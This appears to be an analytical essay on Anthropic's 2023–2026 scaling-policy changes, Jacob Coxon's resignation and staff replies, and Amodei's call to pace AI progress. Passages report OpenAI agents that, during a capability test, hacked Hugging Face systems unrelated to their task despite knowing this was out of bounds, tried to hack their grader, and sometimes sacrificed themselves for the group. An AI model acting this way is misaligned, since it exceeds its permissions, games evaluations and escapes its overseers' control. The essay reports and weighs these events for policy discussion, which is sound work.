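| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| Dramatically accelerate AI progress, fitting about two years of it into one | At least ASL-4 security, able to stop theft by states |

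If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it could not meet the ASL-3 requirements, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

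Anthropic had already loosened some of the 2023 terms. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. Later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time. It had also replaced its promise to keep its finances ready for a pause with a weaker one about setting "expectations with internal stakeholders".

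Version 2.2 also had a new exception, which was almost the opposite of the 2023 footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### What version 3 removed

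Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

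| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that needs safeguards Anthropic lacks | Pause until they are ready | No general duty to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required of Anthropic at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises research projects towards it |
| Doubt about whether a model is dangerous | Treat the threshold as crossed | Publish an assessment of the risks and benefits |
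| A careless rival | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic may cite the rival's risks as a reason to proceed, if its board and trust approve |

The trust in the last row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic still promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It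 must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

After readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other cases, the company clarified in April that it could. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither condition applies. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

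The July revision also clarified that the bar for "highly capable" is high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, the process that many people at Anthropic fear most. The duty to delay therefore begins only when that process is under way or within reach.

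### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, both the board and the trust have to approve the report. It must also say how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old policy required Anthropic to publish much less of this reasoning.

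The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, such as keeping records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic calls these public goals, not "hard commitments". It has met several of them. In October it met the bug-hunting goal, in which it had expressed only "moderate confidence". If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to disclose the failure but does not have to pause its work.

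Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a model. They have 30 days to comment, and the board may decide before they finish.

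These measures could expose a bad decision and embarrass the people who made it. But they leave the decision to Anthropic, whereas the old rules at least specified in advance what it should be.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the original plan had worked. It said that it had built better filters against weapons misuse because it had to comply with its own ASL-3 standard, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that governments had begun to require such policies.

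Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

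Anthropic also made the marginal-risk reply part of its official case, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Under the old rules, changes to the policy had to come from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP, so Amodei shares responsibility for this change. The marginal-risk argument matches the one he made in January. In November, he still said that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and Version 3 relies mostly on their willingness.

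Karnofsky (2026) gave a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the release and written in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset about the loss of "hard commitments", and admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not undo. But he said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones.

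In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said he had never expected companies to stop voluntarily on a large scale. He had hoped conditional promises would create a consensus and lead to regulation. In earlier writing he had recommended "escape clauses" for developers whose rivals ignored the rules. He thought people should expect any completely new way of managing risk to change dramatically. He also thought political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes.

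Karnofsky's record supports what he says about his own views, but his word "always" does not fit Anthropic's first policy well. The closest thing to an escape clause in that policy was the emergency involving a rogue state, and the footnote about other companies counts against his description. His description is accurate for version 2.2.

### Whether the promise was about to bind

Critics said that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later included the change in a list of the company's contradictions. One participant in the discussion said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in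 this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

But crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause. The threshold required ASL-3 security, already in place since May 2025, and a written case about misalignment. The same day, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it had promised similar reports for later models. It is uncertain whether that report would have been good enough, but Anthropic was clearly able to write one.

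The next research threshold was the one that threatened Anthropic's business, because it required security against states. The company doubted that it could reach the strongest form of such security alone, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The critics are therefore right that Anthropic removed the promise because it expected the promise to force a pause, but wrong that the pause was days away.

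In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments it found reasonable. But he gave it credit for the timing, arguing that breaking a promise openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later or rewriting it just before a release.

### A rival three months behind

The versions differ most clearly in a hard case. Suppose Anthropic has a model that could replace all its researchers, but can't show that the model is aligned or that the company's security would stop a state from stealing it. Fixing both problems would take six months, and a rival will have an equally capable model in three.

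Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have to pause for the full six months. The rival's progress would not count as a reason to continue, because the rival is an ordinary competitor, not a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would also have to pause unless the rival lacked equivalent safeguards and three months counted as imminent. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, but it would first have to decide to do so and admit how dangerous the situation was.

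Under version 3.4, the first duty to delay probably wouldn't apply with a three-month gap, because Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor would "soon" catch up. If Anthropic did count as leading, the duty would expire when the rival caught up, well before the six months were over. Any remaining duty to delay would then depend on how careful the rival is.

| | The rival can show its model is safe | The rival cannot |
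|---|---|---|
| **2023, version 1.0** | Pause | Pause |
| **2025, version 2.2** | Pause | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements |
| **2026, version 3.4** | Delay until Anthropic's precautions match the rival's | No duty to delay; publish the reasoning and get the board's and trust's approval |

The new policy therefore requires Anthropic to hold back only when its rival is safe. Anthropic's reason is that if a rival's model is already dangerous, its own adds little to the risk. That is plausible for misuse, since a terrorist who can use one unprotected model gains little from a second. It is less plausible for misalignment, because each misaligned model adds to the chance of disaster.

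Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's unproven model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, which six months' work would reduce to 1%, and that the rival's model has a 6% chance. If the dangers are independent, the total risk is about 9.8% if Anthropic goes ahead and 6.9% if it waits. Going ahead would be safer only if it cut the rival's risk roughly in half, to about 3%. Anthropic might achieve that by using its model for safety research that the rival adopted, or by persuading a government to act. But it would have to do so within three months, with a model it could not trust.

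A shorter pause is easier to defend. If Anthropic waited three months, it would lose its lead but not fall behind, and it could spend the time on the most urgent half of the work. Version 3.4 permits such a pause but does not require it.

### Beliefs, circumstances and credibility

The removal of the promise is poor evidence that Anthropic had stopped believing in the danger. Amodei's warnings grew sharper during 2026, and version 3 still includes demanding recommendations for the industry. The company had instead changed its view of a pause by one developer. In 2023 it asked whether its own models were acceptably safe, and by 2026 it was asking whether its choices made the world safer. A company can make that change sincerely, but the change is also very convenient, because the second question is much harder for an outsider to check.

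Changed circumstances partly explain the removal. The federal government had lost interest in safety rules, and the science of testing had not matured as Anthropic had hoped. One defender of the old policy argued in the discussion that its value had depended on turning voluntary rules into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Competition is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and the biggest ones have since adopted policies of their own. Anthropic also said that the situation it was responding to had not yet happened.

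The promise was weak from the start because Anthropic could amend it. The company's board had to approve changes but only had to consult the trust, and nobody had the power to hold Anthropic to the promise if it changed its mind. One critic in the discussion argued that a pause really depended on whether the company's leaders thought it was a good idea when the time came.

Still, the promise did affect what Anthropic did while the sacrifice was manageable. The company built the ASL-3 safeguards, and it expected that level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its staff. A long pause would be a far larger sacrifice. Going by Kahn's figures, Anthropic was spending about $1.6 billion a month on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of 2026, so in a six-month pause it would have to find another use for nearly $10 billion of capacity. A promise that a company can revise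 is credible only for sacrifices the company will still accept when the time comes to make them, and in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it would not accept a long pause alone.

If Anthropic now believes that only a collective slowdown would work, it should be trying to bring one about. Its roadmap of 19 October included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). It can also still act alone, and it announced a voluntary six-week delay to its next frontier model in November (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). A voluntary delay is better evidence of sincerity than one required by a rule. But rivals and governments can't plan around it, because they don't know what would make Anthropic delay again.

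## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the staff who agreed with him

Little more than six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, one of its researchers resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, announced his departure on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger.

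### Coxon's charges

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in his posts that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, and that neither was acting responsibly. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts in full.

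Coxon then addressed the critics' question of why people who believe this keep building, and gave a different answer for each company. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic, he said, understand the stakes well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Anthropic was founded on this argument, and Coxon accepted that his colleagues believed it.

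He rejected it for two reasons. First, he thought a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Second, he wrote that rushing to solve alignment during a race should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

The confidence needed to justify racing depends on how much a failed attempt at something better would raise the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and that an agreement to slow down would cut it to 10%. If a failed attempt at an agreement would raise the risk to 26%, racing is the better choice only for someone at least 94% sure that the attempt would fail. If failure would raise the risk to 35%, because a careless rival had used the time to take the lead, 60% is enough. Coxon's word "extraordinary" is about right for the confidence needed in the first case and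 too strong for the second. A company that seeks an agreement while it continues to build is closer to the first case, because it gives up little of its lead by asking.

Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

In his posts, he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular safety rule. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because people cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models when they are under pressure to race. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pressing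 on.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up shares he would soon have received, not shares he already owned. He still held equity in OpenAI. Four months is a short time to judge a company, and he worked on building models rather than on safety. If nobody at Anthropic had answered him, readers would have had good reason to discount what he wrote about his colleagues' beliefs.

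### The replies

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same post, he estimated the chance at over 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

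Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety research teams, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible competitors. He added that developers' methods can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

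Marks added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Marks had signed an open letter in July in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it.

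Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". News reports counted him among Anthropic's staff, but he had left two weeks earlier.

Anthropic officially responded by telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the software blogger paddo. But on 13 September, Amodei told CNN that his agreement with Coxon far outweighed his disagreement. He had called for a slower pace in an essay one day earlier, as PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

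Paddo argued that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but not the solution. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei also left Anthropic to decide its own speed, which Coxon had objected to in his remark about Slack.

### What Hubinger's figure covers

Hubinger's "over 10%" is his own estimate, not Anthropic's. It covers the danger from AI built by anyone, so it is not the chance that Claude will kill everyone.

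Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). That fits his view that researchers have so far met only the easy problems. In his view, almost all of the 10% risk over a decade comes from later, much more capable models, rather than being spread evenly at about 1% a year. His estimate is therefore a weak argument for withdrawing Claude, but a much stronger one against building its successors faster than researchers learn to align them.

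Hubinger's figure is unremarkable among specialists. Nolan compared it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Those questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more worried than the typical respondent was, though his number is of the same order of magnitude.

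### Sincerity after the replies

Hubinger's reply made it harder to argue that people at Anthropic don't mean what they say. Axios reported that many people saw the reply, which came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing. If it was a disaster, he presumably meant what he said. Marketing doesn't explain well why he admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, since the company promotes itself as more careful than its competitors.

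A reader might start with even odds that Anthropic's safety leaders are sincere, and assume that 10% of sincere people in Hubinger's job would publish such an admission just before a share sale, compared with 1% of insincere people. The admission would then raise the odds of sincerity to 10 to 1, or about 91%. If 5% of insincere people would publish it, because they thought fear would help sell shares, the odds would rise only to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The assumed percentages are invented, but the admission is evidence of sincerity in both cases.

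Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that Hubinger, his former manager, "means it". He pointed out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. Benton added that many of his other former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building.

Marks's and Benton's confirmations add less than Hubinger's, because Hubinger had already made it easier to speak. Worried people are also more likely to post than calm ones. Paddo noted that Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once they see others reveal it. Such a cascade is evidence of what the people who spoke believe, but it doesn't show how many of their silent colleagues agree.

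The original accusation was about Anthropic's leaders. The best evidence about them is Amodei's own statement to CNN and Marks's remark that worry rises with seniority among employees. Marks did not explain why it does. Senior people may see more alarming evidence, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried, so its longest-serving staff would be unusually worried even if they had learnt nothing alarming since. The remark is therefore good evidence that the leaders are afraid, but weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

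Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the frontier companies shares his views, but thought they were wrong. He considered the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", although he took AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. He wrote that people at Anthropic and OpenAI work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He acknowledged that many of them had predicted the progress of AI better than he had, but said that did not make their next prediction correct. He expects recursive self-improvement to give much smaller returns than they do, because AI still lacks people's intuition and creativity and people remain a bottleneck in building models.

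One of his readers replied that the Hugging Face attack had already shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company during a test of their abilities. According to the reader, investigators found that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and sometimes expressed hesitation, but rarely stopped. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that today's systems are under control, but it doesn't settle how quickly AI will improve itself, which is the main disagreement between Lambert and the companies' staff.

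### The duty to slow down

If Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, their defence depends on the marginal-risk argument. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) thought the episode exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", because nobody involved believes they can stop alone.

Marks, a senior researcher at Anthropic, gave a less flattering explanation than this, because he named commercial incentives as well as the race. The marginal-risk argument can't justify any speed that comes from wanting revenue, unless Anthropic needs that revenue to stay at the frontier. Marks was writing about AI developers in general and did not say how much weight either motive has at Anthropic.

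The argument gives Anthropic no excuse for failing to seek a collective slowdown, even if it justifies not slowing down alone. Benton thought the technical means for managing the pace could be built, but that political will and legal protection were missing, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust lawsuits. He would consider even holding progress at its present speed a success, because the companies are trying to go much faster.

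### The public reaction

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, when he warned that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who was already working on legislation to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for fellow senators.

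Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed much of the difference to timing. Americans had turned against data centres during the year, and 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also pointed to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

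Some sceptics suspected an organised campaign, because the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. Lambert thought Coxon had probably asked safety groups to help spread the news, which is normal practice, and that nobody had expected it to reach so many people. Even if Coxon planned the publicity, that would not explain why Anthropic staff confirmed what he wrote.

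Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. The comparison is too kind to AI companies in that passengers can refuse to board, while nobody can opt out of human extinction. It is also too harsh, because Boeing can keep its passengers safe by canceling a dangerous aircraft, but if Anthropic cancels a dangerous model, a competitor may build a similar one and expose the same people to it. Regulators can stop every manufacturer from flying an unsafe aircraft, and many AI researchers are asking governments to develop roughly the same power over AI.

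Cal Newport responded angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published the day after the resignation. He wrote that Anthropic's representatives were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction that they probably could not keep from going off by accident. He welcomed AI critic Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggested that Congress might act next. Newport believes the warnings are false, but his complaint holds either way, because it is that people who think they are endangering everyone have no right to carry on. He also wrote that the staff had declared "no interest in stopping", but Marks had said nearly the opposite about many of his colleagues.

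A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon's only direct appeal was to researchers at the companies. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

### Whether someone who believes this should stay

Benton said his friends can either stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. The company faces the same dilemma on a larger scale, but the answer may differ from one employee to the next because it depends on what each person does and who would replace them.

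Coxon, who made models more capable, had a stronger case for leaving than safety researchers such as Hubinger or Marks. Some invented numbers illustrate why. If a pretraining researcher's work adds 10 units of risk and a replacement's would add 9, leaving removes 1 unit. If a safety researcher's work removes 10 units and a replacement's would remove only 6, leaving adds 4 units, unless the researcher can do at least that much good elsewhere. The safety researcher's case for staying weakens if the same work also helps the company sell models and move faster. If that effect adds 5 units of risk, or 3 when the replacement does the work, leaving adds only 2 units.

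Marks stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Benton had also worked on safety, but decided he could do more from outside. He moved to METR, the evaluation group, because he thinks governments will not restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see the frontier. He wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, returned to the company in the week that Coxon resigned, joining its board and its safety committee. He did so although he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

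Coxon's resignation brought more attention to the risk than any internal memo could have, so it is a poor example for the argument, made by the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, that he would have done more good by raising his concerns inside Anthropic. Hubinger's support also contributed to that attention. Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when he backed it, and his backing had that effect because he still ran the team responsible for the problem. If every worried researcher had already left, nobody inside could have confirmed what Coxon said.

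Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked them to leave anyway. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published on 8 October, addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all the companies' far greater information and resources. But he thought that their safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, since these efforts sometimes conflict with releasing the next model.

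He rejected the argument that America must win the AI race against China, and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He thought neither country nor any of the companies was prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, it matters much less which of them wins, and a careful employee achieves little by helping a careful company to lead. His argument applies less to people such as Marks, who might reduce the risk whichever company wins by finding methods that all of them could use.

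Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero gives researchers another place to work, which makes it easier for them to leave frontier companies. But it does not control the models those companies are training, and the companies would still need someone to test those models.

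Counting risks in this way leaves out an older objection. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he abhors. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take the job. Williams thought that a theory that simply requires George to accept misses something, because people have a responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for the actions of others. A researcher could agree that leaving would change almost nothing and still refuse to train a model that might kill everyone. Safety researchers can answer that their own work is not the harmful part, though that answer is harder to defend if the company uses their results to justify a release.

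Former employees also doubt that people inside can judge these questions well. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, remembers a mixture of fear and greed that paralysed him. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he grants that many people there wholeheartedly pursue the good and that the company has made serious sacrifices. But he thinks it seeks power as long as doing so doesn't make it look worse than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If he is right, employees are comparing their company with its worst rival when they should be asking whether its conduct is acceptable.

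Someone who stays can still leave later, when the evidence may be clearer. Neither Hubinger nor Marks said in his reply what evidence would make him leave. Bengio's history suggests that the moment to leave is easy to miss. He wrote that for years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time, because believing this let him keep doing the work he loved.

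## Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He called this pacing, meaning that capabilities would keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Eight months earlier he had ruled out even a substantial slowdown.

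### From "untenable" to "must"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself wherever there is enough data and computing power. He also argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian states would keep going, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. In an earlier interview, he had said that even his modest proposals had set "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him.

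The main obstacle to a slowdown was the lack of enforcement. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer to have more time, but that an enforceable agreement for both America and China to slow down would be very hard to reach. He thought that if America stopped selling China advanced chips, the race would mostly be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the two of them could work something out.

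By June, Anthropic was discussing a slowdown more openly. It argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company would only change who leads, but it also raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead examined that possibility in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

The open letter that Marks signed followed in July. According to Fist and Khan, two policy researchers, its signatories came from every US frontier company and wanted the government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open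 Letter*. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown yet. In September Amodei said it was time to slow down, although nobody had finished building the tools.

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. He had clearly changed his position on slowing AI development, but not on stopping it. In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He now wanted to gain "an extra year or two", and in January he had thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. The extra time could therefore double the wait, which would be a substantial slowdown.

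Amodei's reasons for the change show that slowing down had become more necessary, but not that it had become more possible. The formula for building AI was no more complicated than in January, and China was still developing AI, but support for slowing down had changed. Some readers of the January essay had noticed that Amodei demanded strong evidence from people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity, yet treated it as nearly certain that a slowdown would fail. He had called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. The belief that nobody will slow down can be self-fulfilling too, because a chief executive who announces it gives competitors a reason to keep racing.

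### Faster progress and a swarm of agents

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He thought this process, if unrestrained, could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it very carefully or not at all.

The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei stressed that the swarm of agents had attacked systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance, and that some agents had sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

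Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That meets the damage threshold for a "catastrophe" in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, so he was warning that AI might be able to cause a catastrophe, by his own company's definition, between March and September 2027.

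The two reasons strengthen each other. Slower progress would give developers years to correct the faults that the swarm revealed, and rapid progress would be less alarming if agents reliably did what people intended. Amodei also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

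### What an extra year or two would buy

People had proposed a pause before, most famously in a 2023 open letter. Amodei wrote that the idea made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

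This is persuasive about experiments on models, but governments could have used the time to write laws, train inspectors and work out how to verify an international agreement, none of which requires a capable model. The employees who signed the July letter were still asking for some of these measures three years later. Amodei himself wrote that a slower pace would give the public more time to decide how to use AI.

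His argument could also justify waiting again, because researchers will learn more from the models of 2027 than from those of 2026. Suppose a year of research on next year's models would be twice as useful as a year on today's, but there is some chance that next year will be too late to slow down. Waiting is then better only if that chance is below 50%. Amodei didn't make this calculation, but his warning about the next 6 to 12 months is a good reason to stop waiting.

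He thought that even one or two extra years before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He gave no figure for the reduction. The slowdown required depends on how far away those levels are:

| Time to critical capability at full speed | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
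|---|---|---|
| One year | One half of full speed | One third |
| Two years | Two thirds | One half |

One way to slow progress would be to limit the computing power used in training. Epoch AI estimates that this computing power grows four- to fivefold a year and that better methods contribute the equivalent of another threefold increase. If those estimates hold, a year of progress would take about 2.4 years if computing power were frozen, which is within the range Amodei wants. But if AI doubled the speed at which methods improve, a year of progress would take only about 1.7 years under the same freeze. The more AI contributes to AI research, the less a limit on computing power delays progress, so an effective limit would also have to cover the research.

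### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, including how a company trains its models | Any company can act alone. **Anthropic committed to this step immediately** |
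| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Anthropic's competitors, and governments where the law stands in the way |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and face the difficulty of verifying them | The United States, its allies and China |

Amodei also wanted governments to require other frontier companies to match the first step. As he summarised the third step in November, the United States would keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China.

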